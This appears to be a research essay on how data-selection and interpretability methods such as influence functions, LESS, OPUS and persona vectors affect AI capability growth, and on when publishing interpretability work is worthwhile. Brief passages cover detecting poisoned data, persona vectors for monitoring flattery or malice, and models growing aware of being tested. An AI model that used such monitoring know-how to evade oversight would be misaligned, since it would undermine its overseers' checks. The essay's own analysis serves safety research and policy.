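The theory is also shaky for language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and that the effect of removing one example depends strongly on random variation between training runs. They tested the methods by training pairs of GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on all the data, and the other on the same data without sentences that had a certain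 property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself") or a particular fact. They checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property.

That is a bigger problem for explaining a model than for choosing its data, because a document can teach a model something useful without containing the answer to a test question. To choose data, a lab scores every candidate document against a set of target questions and keeps the best-scoring ones.

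### Gains over random text

The best-known test on pretraining data is *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024). It used datamodels, which predict a model's loss from the list of documents in its training set. In the simplest version, each document raises or lowers the loss by a fixed amount. The researchers estimated these amounts from gradients for 217 million passages of web text, using four models of 125 million weights and three language tasks as targets. They then trained larger models on the passages predicted to help most and tested them on 15 benchmarks. A model with 1.3 billion weights matched one trained on random web text with twice the compute. Selecting text with a quality classifier, by word statistics or by removing near-duplicates did no better than choosing at random.

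A twofold gain is larger than any of the gating gains. If a frontier lab got the same gain while other software improvements kept tripling efficiency every year, it would reach a given capability 3.3 months sooner when compute grows fourfold a year, and 5.5 months sooner when compute grows 1.5-fold. But frontier labs do not train on random web text, so their gain would probably be smaller. The method also ranks passages without explaining why they help, and some of those it favoured for quiz and algorithm questions looked like nonsense.

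Datamodels are nonetheless a clear case of a safety tool being used to improve capability. Researchers had used them mainly for reliability, to detect poisoned training data and test questions leaked into training sets, before Engstrom and colleagues used them to make models stronger.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) also aimed to improve capability, but through fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on example tasks. From about 270,000 examples, the researchers selected the 5% whose gradients best matched those of a few examples from the target task. The table shows test scores for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. BM25 is a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the target.

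| Test | Random 5% | BM25's 5% | LESS's 5% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 46.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 38.9 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

Training on the selected 5% beat training on the full dataset in five of nine comparisons across three models and the three tests. Models with as few as 14 million weights could pick useful training examples for much larger ones.

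### The cost of scoring

These comparisons gave each method the same amount of training data, but not the same total compute. Computing a document's gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and so does training on the document. Scoring every candidate with a model the same size as the one being trained therefore takes about as much compute as training on all of them once.

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted the compute used to score training data. They fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion weights on up to about 100 million tokens. The table compares each method's scoring compute with the compute for one pass through all the training data.

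| Selection method | Scoring compute (FLOP) | Share of one pass, 7-billion-weight model | Share of one pass, 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10^8 | almost none | almost none |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 4.4 × 10^16 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10^18 | 33% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10^18 | 176% | 16% |

At equal total compute, BM25 and embeddings, which are short numerical summaries from a small model, beat LESS and perplexity for models with 7 and 13 billion weights. LESS and perplexity did better only at 70 billion. Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity is worth its compute when the model being trained is about five times the size of the model that scores the data, and LESS when it is about ten times the size. A lab can also reuse LESS's gradients across target tasks, but with a 7-billion-weight model LESS needed about 20 tasks to beat the methods that use less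 compute.

The twofold gain in *DsDm* needs the same qualification. Computing gradients for 217 million passages, or about 220 billion tokens, on four small models took roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is more than three times the compute for training the 1.3-billion-weight model, so selection used more compute than it saved. For a model with 100 billion weights, the scoring would add about 4% to the training compute if the pool stayed 8.5 times as large as the training text. But this assumes that rankings from models with 125 million weights still hold for models 800 times as large, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tested them on models about ten times as large.

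Newer methods reduce the computation needed in other ways. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes methods that compare gradients during training, which avoids computing them separately, and *ZOIF* (2026) estimates influence from forward passes alone.

*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent test. At every training step, its method estimates which passages in a batch would move the weights in the most useful direction under the lab's own optimiser, and trains only on those. Because it compresses the gradients, it adds only 4.7% to the compute. Wang and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models on web text, the larger with 1.5 billion weights. Selecting text this way improved accuracy by an average of 2.2% over random selection across ten benchmarks, and 30 billion selected tokens worked better than 200 billion unselected ones. However,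 they judged usefulness against passages that resembled benchmark questions, so part of the gain may be specific to those tests.

Relying too much on influence scores can also reduce the variety of the training data, as *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) warns. If each document is scored separately, two copies of a good passage get the same high rank, although the model learns almost nothing new from the second. OPUS counters this by choosing data partly at random and penalising redundancy.

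### Features and persona vectors

Influence methods estimate how a document changes a model's weights, while interpretability methods in the strict sense measure what the document activates inside the model. A sparse autoencoder can describe each training example by the few features it activates. A lab can then count how often each feature occurs and add examples that activate the rare or missing ones.

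*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) applies this idea to images. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of CLIP, a model that links images with text, and uses the common and rare features to balance typical images with unusual ones. *Mind the Tail* (2026) also uses sparse features to select images and reports results on ImageNet. For language models, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work that used features to prune fine-tuning data. It also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, so two labs could choose different examples from the same pool. This may have a limited effect, since the unstable features carry little information.

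These methods all aim to improve capability or training efficiency, but they concern images or fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about pretraining. Features might guide data selection better than raw activations do. One baseline in Xia and colleagues' study chose examples whose final-layer activations resembled the target's, and it scored below random selection on all three tests.

Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 for safety purposes. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. To find it, researchers start from a description of the trait, prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference between the average activations in the two cases. To screen a training example, they measure how much further its activations point along the vector than those of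 the model's own answer to the same prompt. A high value suggests that training on the example would strengthen the trait, so the lab can remove the example. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, labs can also use persona vectors to monitor a model, or apply them during fine-tuning to keep it from acquiring the trait.

Screening needs no gradients, although generating the model's own answers takes compute. The method isn't limited to bad traits, so a lab could in principle look for a vector that corresponds to careful reasoning and select data that strengthens it. A published safety technique could therefore help with capability too.

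### Filters that need no understanding

Labs already have ways to choose data without studying the model. A perplexity filter scores each text by how well a small model predicts it and keeps those whose scores fall in a chosen range. Deduplication removes copies, and labs can choose the mixture of sources by trial and error with small models. A quality classifier learns to distinguish a trusted collection of text from ordinary web pages, and the lab keeps the pages that most resemble the trusted text.

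Filtering training data with classifiers works, though not quite for the reason their designers intended. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that classifier-filtered data improves a model's scores on later tasks without necessarily improving its predictions on the trusted text. Training on the filtered web pages could beat training on a sufficiently large trusted collection, which they attribute to the classifier in effect filtering the trusted collection too.

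Influence methods have no consistent advantage over such baselines. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at everything, and in some applications a simple classifier matched or beat the influence methods. But the pretraining test continued training for only 200 steps, so it can't show how selection would affect a whole run. OPUS did better than the standard classifiers in its own tests, and combining the two improved efficiency further.

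An explanation of why certain documents help a model could still be more useful than a ranking of documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a ranking applies to one model and one pool of text, whereas a lab could turn an explanation into a reusable filter that takes little compute to run.

Coalson and colleagues tried to make a model with 160 million weights less toxic by using influence functions to trace its toxic output to training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half cut it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%. The scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. After separating these, the researchers penalised about 2% of the tokens during training. Toxicity fell four- to tenfold in models of up to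 a billion weights, with little loss of fluency.

In this case, understanding the scores made them useful. But Coalson and colleagues tested their method on the same text collection in which they had found the pattern, and nobody has shown that it beats a low-compute classifier for individual tokens once the resources used in the investigation are counted. Matlin and colleagues propose such a test for pretraining data in general. Researchers would find a useful property in one collection, turn it into a filter, and compare it on a new collection with perplexity filters, classifiers and data mixtures, giving every method the same total compute. Matlin and colleagues ran no experiments, and they accept that their position fails if filters derived from influence methods don't outperform the others.

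### When text runs short but chips do not

These selection methods all need a pool larger than the model can use. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite case, in which a lab has little text and plenty of compute. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as it helped. At sizes of at least 330 million weights, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually beat those trained on any of the filtered versions.

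Larger models even learned from damaged text. When Mohri and colleagues added web documents with the words in random order to the training data, a model with 330 million weights eventually did better than one trained without them. The researchers suggest that large models can handle bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, whereas small models don't have room to do this.

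The more text there is, the more compute it takes for training on unfiltered text to beat training on filtered text. For a model with a billion weights, unfiltered text overtook one of the standard filters after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. For all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that this would take about 10^30 FLOP, so a lab capped at 10^26 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of that, should keep filtering.

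*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues that how strictly a developer should filter data depends on the amount of compute. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered public dataset, keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. A dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need seven passes over it, and the sparsest design in Nesov's estimates would need seventeen, which is past the point where repetition helps. A looser filter that keeps 13% of the Common Crawl pool would leave about 31 trillion tokens, enough to train the dense model in one pass and the sparse one in two.

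These results weaken the case for data selection as the main way understanding would matter in a data-limited slowdown. A lab with spare chips and too little text would do best to discard less text and repeat it more, which takes no knowledge of what the model has learned. Mohri and colleagues did not test sparse models, synthetic text, later stages of training or influence-based selection. The case is stronger under a compute cap or a chip shortage, because text is plentiful relative to compute and a method like OPUS could save much of the training compute. But the largest model in the OPUS tests took only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to train on 30 billion tokens, and a 10^26 FLOP run is more than 300,000 times larger. Standard filters also remain a low-compute alternative.

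Understanding models may be more useful to a data-limited lab when it decides which new text to produce. Matlin and colleagues stress that a document's value depends on what the model already knows, so text that once taught it the most may now teach it nothing. If a lab could identify which prerequisites for a skill the model lacks, it could commission synthetic data or expert-written problems to supply them. As early evidence that data can shape a model's internals in this way, Matlin and colleagues cite an experiment in which targeted changes to pretraining data altered the emergence of interpretable attention heads. The model's ability to learn from its input changed at the same time.

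## Labs with more and with less research compute

The cases so far show what researchers gained by studying models, but not whether a lab does more of this work when it has less compute. Comparing labs with more and less compute provides a rough natural experiment, since labs also differ in staff, data and how much they publish. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, while US export controls have limited which chips Chinese labs can buy.

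### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best evidence on research with plentiful compute is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and interviewed about fifteen employees (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR never tried the unreleased models itself.

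Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the benchmark tasks' difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

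Most of the evidence behind the headline is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers. The company therefore believes its competitors would benefit from knowing how its research got faster, which is a form of the spillover worry.

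The public data also fit a one-off jump followed by slower acceleration. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If the jump came from the size of those models, it would be a gain from scaling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but training compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in steps.

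### How much of the speed-up is due to research compute

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Two of the eleven researchers it quoted mentioned hiring. METR's confident statement about compute covers only training runs. Tadepalli objects that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute should get part of the credit.

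The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have K times as many ideas to test, so each extra chip-hour is worth more than before. If chips cost the same however many the lab uses, the lab gains most by raising research compute K-fold as well, and the pace rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

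On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55% of that increase and research compute for 45%. If METR's 80% divides the same way, AI labour accounts for 44% and research compute for 36%, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

The assumption that chips cost the same is too simple. A lab that wants more research compute has to bid for scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost of the next chip-hour rises by η% for each 1% of extra compute, the lab adds less compute and AI's share of the joint gain becomes

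(0.55 + η) / (1 + η).

The table works this out for a lab whose researchers become four times as productive.

| Rise in the cost of a chip-hour each time research compute doubles | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of METR's whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5× | 2.0× | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 81% | 64% |

These figures agree with Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. According to the summary, AI's share reaches 80% only if costs rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli finds it implausible that Anthropic added so little compute, because allocating compute is one of a frontier lab's most important decisions.

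Tadepalli's correction also changes how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra reasoned that to double overall progress, software has to improve two to three times as fast, because training compute did not speed up. If labour and compute matter equally and research compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Cotra settled on about tenfold, since easy ideas run out sooner when research is faster. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their speed-up at about twelvefold, which METR regarded as very loose evidence. But if research compute rose as much as labour, labour would need to rise only two- or threefold at first.

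Whether to credit AI or compute depends partly on the question. Anthropic might never have bought the extra compute without AI to make use of it, so someone asking what AI caused could reasonably credit it with compute's contribution too. But predicting the effects of a slowdown requires estimating what would have happened without the extra compute. If research compute had stayed on its old trend, researchers who were four times as productive would have raised the pace of progress 2.1-fold instead of fourfold. A lab with more productive researchers loses more progress when it can't give them more chips.

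Nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast its research compute has grown. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, tracks only total spending, and growth at a steady rate does not by itself produce an acceleration. Tadepalli's explanation requires research's share of the total to have risen. It may have, because Anthropic kept most of its training runs below 10^26 FLOP while its stock of chips multiplied.

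Anthropic has begun to disclose how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. It gives only a snapshot of each, so readers can't tell whether research took a growing share of compute over the past year. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped that part midway through. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor the figures.

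### What Anthropic's researchers did with the extra capacity

Some of the interviews show how research changes when both labour and chips are plentiful. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding an idea could take up to two days. With AI, they now try far more. Barlark quotes another as saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. When an AI agent can code another experiment in minutes and the lab has the chips to run it, trial and error takes less effort relative to working out why earlier experiments failed.

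But the researcher also said that code no longer held them back, only ideas and compute. Studying a model's internals could give researchers ideas or help them choose which ideas should get compute, and both would matter more if compute stopped growing.

METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for predicting a slowdown. Tadepalli says experiments are not a bottleneck because Anthropic can buy more compute, which it could not do under a cap or in a chip shortage.

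### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

The usual example of progress with little compute is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Training it took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, took about 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million, on H100s) and performed similarly or worse. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that export controls can't prevent a country from building models near the frontier.

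Nearly all of the saving comes from one design choice. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but activates only 37 billion for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6 × N × D then gives

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The ratio is again about eleven, so a chip at DeepSeek did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as one at Meta. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the slower links, but their model was cheaper mainly because it needed less arithmetic.

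Researchers at Google published the modern form of the sparse model in 2017, so chip scarcity did not produce this design. By 2022 they had a sparse model that trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. Meta knew of the technique but chose a dense design for Llama because it is more stable to train, a choice open to a lab with plenty of chips. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama therefore makes the saving from sparse models look like a breakthrough by DeepSeek. A fairer comparison would be with a sparse model from a lab with more compute, but the American labs that probably had one did not publish the details.

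Other differences also inflate the ratio. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, five months of ordinary software progress would account for a factor of 2.1. The two companies used different training data, which Sanderson and colleagues could not correct for. DeepSeek may also have benefited from distillation, since OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Some people doubt the reported chip hours altogether.

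An elevenfold gain is also less exceptional than it looks. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency gains, often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and very occasionally tenfold. Thirteen 1.2-fold gains, or three or four twofold gains, would together produce roughly an elevenfold gain.

The figure of 2.788 million hours covers the training of the final model but not DeepSeek's earlier experiments, so it shows how little compute a good recipe needs, not how much DeepSeek used to find it. DeepSeek's chief executive considered the company short of chips. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and blamed the bans on chip shipments. The gap in resources has since become very large. Epoch AI estimates, from the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If an H800 counts as one H100,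 those chips could supply all the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run in under two hours.

### Where the Chinese labs' ideas came from

DeepSeek's other main changes responded to the hardware. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values, so the model needs less memory when it runs. Mixed-precision training does much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which reduces memory use and data movement. Engineers can develop both methods by identifying which resource is short, without explaining anything the network has learned.

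Understanding played a larger role in a later DeepSeek project, *Native Sparse Attention* (2025). The researchers wanted each token to attend to only part of a long text. Chips read memory faster in continuous blocks than in scattered pieces, so a method that selects whole blocks of tokens would suit them. The researchers then plotted the attention scores of an ordinary trained transformer and saw that high scores tended to cluster among neighbouring tokens, which suggested that selecting blocks would lose little. According to figures that Sanderson and colleagues cite, the resulting design made the forward pass nine times as fast and the backward pass six times as fast. Plotting attention scores is a very simple kind of interpretability, but here it came before the design and influenced it.

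Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that an optimiser called Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW, the standard optimiser. Moonshot worked out how to use Muon in large models, but outside researchers had developed it and set records with it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

The table sets these changes beside the two gates from Alibaba's Qwen team.

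| Change | Lab | Main source of the idea | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse layers | DeepSeek | Earlier research at Google | Arithmetic |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | Memory limits | Memory when the model runs |
| 8-bit training | DeepSeek | Hardware limits | Memory and data movement |
| Native sparse attention | DeepSeek | Hardware limits and a study of attention scores | Time on long texts |
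| Muon | Moonshot | Outside researchers' contest entries | Arithmetic |
| Gated attention | Alibaba | Trial and error, explained afterwards | Arithmetic |
| Gate after normalisation | Alibaba | A theory of a trained model's internals | Mainly failed or unstable training |

Understanding came before the change in two of the seven cases. One of them, sparse attention, saves a great deal of time on long texts, while the other, the second gate, lowered the loss by less than 1%. Seven well-known examples are not a fair sample, though, and published papers tend to make the path to a discovery look tidier than it was.

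Chip-limited labs can still do a lot of trial and error. The Qwen team's comparison of gates used roughly a twenty-seventh of the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, and Ant Group trained more than 300 models for a single study. These labs have few chips compared with OpenAI but far more than a university group, so their behaviour may not show what a lab would do if it could barely run experiments.

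A shortage of chips does not explain which labs study their models most closely. Anthropic discovered induction heads and did much of the early work on sparse autoencoders, and it has had far more compute than DeepSeek. It funds interpretability largely because of safety. Neither American nor Chinese labs publish what share of their researchers work on understanding models, which we would need to know to tell whether scarcity encourages that work.

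### Copying from labs that have more

Chinese labs relied partly on discoveries made with other labs' compute. They started from transformers and sparse models that Google had developed, and they could see from American releases which abilities were within reach. If DeepSeek or others also trained on the outputs of stronger models, some of the compute behind those outputs should count toward the total used to build their models. The efficiency of labs with less compute then depends partly on compute used at other labs.

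This would change if every lab faced the same limit, because no lab could train a much larger model for others to imitate. Labs could still copy each other's published methods. This already happens in both directions, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish more about their designs than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

A compute shortage that affected all labs would also slow the search for methods that help only at scale. Epoch AI notes that frontier labs now regard experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s as small, though they would have been large a few years ago. Labs that can't run such experiments have relied on others to find these methods first, but that wouldn't work if no lab could run the experiments.

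### The November 2026 chip rule

A new US rule could offer a cleaner test than comparing DeepSeek with Meta, because it may change one lab's compute without changing its staff or methods. Chinese labs could previously use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

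The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its present pace. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace halves when research compute falls to about a fifth of its present level and labour stays the same. If labour shrinks in proportion to compute because the company's AI agents run on the same chips, losing half the compute also halves the pace.

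The forecast is second-hand, and the gap could also be longer because the final training run takes longer on fewer chips. Still, the forecast suggests that Moonshot, which already works hard on efficiency, does not expect cleverer methods to make up for most of the compute it would lose.

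## How the case for publishing interpretability work changes by scenario

A result about a model's internals can help both safety and capability researchers. Publishing it is worthwhile if the help to safety exceeds the harm from faster capabilities. When scaling slows, that harm can grow, but the benefit to safety also changes.

### The debate over openness

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, start out in favour of publishing this research, which explains a network through its internal parts. Alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people intend, probably needs many people, and newcomers can't build on documents that circulate privately. Authors who expect readers also check their work more carefully.

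They weigh this against the spillover into capabilities. A result can contain an improvement, or it can prompt capability researchers to look for one, as the work on induction heads did for H3. Interpretability tools can also speed up ordinary development. If a lab can tell from the internals whether the model has learned a concept, it can adjust its fine-tuning faster.

Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They are not very reassured by this, because they expect tools that are more useful for safety to be more useful for capabilities too, and the tools of 2023 may have been harmless only because they were weak. They also expect a few findings to have most of the effect, so five harmless publications would be weak evidence that the next major one will be harmless.

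One proposal is to release work in stages, because researchers can share a result more widely later but can't take it back. A result that could help capabilities a lot would go first to a few trusted people. A safety forum reaches more readers, many of whom care about alignment, while a preprint or a major conference reaches an audience that mostly doesn't.

The safety researcher Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports interpretability research but wants researchers to keep results private once the results could significantly advance the frontier. He guessed at the time that the field was not close to that point and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expects that if interpretability becomes good enough to matter for safety, it will produce serious capability gains before it makes AI safe. He would prefer a network of people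 across organisations who share findings freely and promise not to use them to push capabilities. He thinks closing direct capabilities research is much more important than closing interpretability research.

One commenter replied that Soares underestimates the harm of secrecy, because interpretability depends on tools as well as insights, and tools improve when thousands of people use and repair them. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models. Hobbhahn (2022) had already argued in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that such tools, used correctly, improve alignment much more than capabilities, though not all of them do.

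Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, opposes secrecy because interpretability is important and the field is still bad at it. He cares more about which research people choose to do, and would be sad if the field gave the most status to making models better. Potts would welcome more research that improves models, and labs short of compute would have a reason to pay for it.

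### What a slowdown does to the balance

The benefit and the harm can share one unit, months of safety work. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a level that takes R times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of G a year. Safety researchers then have

T = 12 × ln R / ln G

months. A published finding makes training g times as efficient at every lab, which brings the dangerous level forward by

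c = 12 × ln g / ln G

months. It also speeds up safety research by a fraction p, so researchers complete (1 + p) × (T − c) months' worth of work instead of T. Publishing therefore helps if

p > c / (T − c), where c / T = ln g / ln R.

The growth rate G cancels out. A slowdown that changes only G makes the spillover larger in months, but it also gives safety researchers more months to use the finding, so the case for publishing stays the same.

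The table assumes that R is 144, or two years of growth at the 12-fold annual rate used in earlier examples, and that the finding is worth 1.1×, about as much as the Qwen team's attention gate in its smaller model. The last two columns give the net change in months of safety work for findings that speed up safety research by 3% and 1%.

| Scenario | Growth in effective compute per year | Months to the dangerous level | Months lost by publishing | Net effect at 3% | Net effect at 1% |
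|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | 12× | 24 | 0.46 | +0.25 | −0.22 |
| Data-limited slowdown | 6× | 33 | 0.64 | +0.34 | −0.31 |
| Supply-limited slowdown | 3.5× | 48 | 0.92 | +0.49 | −0.45 |
| Agreed cap on training runs | 3× | 54 | 1.04 | +0.56 | −0.51 |

The break-even point is 2% in every row. The finding that speeds up safety research by 3% is worth publishing in all four scenarios, and the finding that speeds it up by 1% is worth publishing in none, although the spillover more than doubles from the top row to the bottom. By the same formula, the commenter's trade of six months in five years is worthwhile if public tools speed up safety research by more than 11%.

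The table's estimate of the harm is probably too high, because labs often find the same improvement independently. If they would have found this one within a year anyway, they would have the 1.1× gain well before the dangerous level, and publishing wouldn't change when they reach that level unless the head start sped up their other research. Safety researchers would still gain a year of faster work, so even the 1% finding would be worth publishing, though the benefit would be only about four days' worth of progress. A slowdown gives labs more time to rediscover improvements before the dangerous level, but a chip shortage also slows rediscovery by trial and error.

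A slowdown also lowers the bar for publishing later findings. After a year of continued scaling, the labs are a 12-fold increase away from the dangerous level, and the same 1.1× finding has to speed up safety research by 4.0% to be worth publishing. After a year of the supply-limited slowdown, they are a 42-fold increase away, and the finding has to speed up safety research by only 2.6%.

### The four scenarios in turn

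The table gives the finding the same value in every scenario, but a slowdown can change how much the finding helps capabilities (g), how much it helps safety (p) and how many labs can use it.

With *continued scaling*, a gain as small as 1.1× matters little unless it grows with the size of the training run. Any lab with a frontier budget can test a published idea at full scale, so many labs can use it. The safety value is limited while new models replace old ones every few months, but it may be rising. Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing alignment to get worse as pretraining loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested. Methods that examine models' internals would then have fewer good alternatives.

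In a *supply-limited slowdown*, findings that save experiments become more valuable for capabilities and findings that only suggest more experiments become less valuable, provided labour can't easily replace compute. A commenter on Soares's post had heard in 2023 that tinkering would become harder and more expensive as models grew, and that capability researchers might then turn to interpretability for ideas. However, fewer labs could test those ideas at scale. Safety researchers would have more time, but university groups and nonprofits would run out of chips first. The ratio of safety benefit to capability benefit probably improves for work on small models and worsens for work that needs dozens of large training runs.

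The case for publishing is weakest in a *data-limited slowdown*. Findings about which skills a model lacks become much more valuable for improving capabilities, and nearly every lab could use them, because all labs run short of the same text. The safety value rises little, because labs can keep improving and releasing models through reinforcement learning.

Under an *agreed cap*, the effect depends on what the cap covers. If it limits only the largest training run, better software becomes the main way to improve models, and labs have plenty of chips for testing published ideas, including labs in countries that never agreed to the cap. Published work then contributes more to capabilities and more labs use it, but there is also more time for safety work. Publishing is easiest to justify if the cap limits research compute, because labs are much less able to test ideas while safety teams gain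 chips. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of compute for research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

A compute cap would still miss some of the spillover. Larsen and Dean count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, so much interpretability would fall under their limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would exempt narrow safety activities and would rather count too much as capabilities than too little. But they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for experiments, but one person studying a small model for a month can produce an explanation that every lab finds useful.

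### More time for interpretability to mature

The safety benefit of a publication also depends on whether interpretability is ready in time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, and he bet strongly that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a country of geniuses in a data centre could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped export controls would provide a lead of one or two years over China. That lead could determine whether a working scan exists in time.

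Amodei estimates that the scan will arrive between 2030 and 2035. With the table's invented figures, models reach the dangerous level at the end of 2028 under continued scaling, before that range begins, and at the end of 2030 in the supply-limited slowdown, just inside it. Publications that speed up the field a little may achieve nothing if the field would be years late, but they matter a great deal if it would be a few months late, which a slowdown makes more likely.

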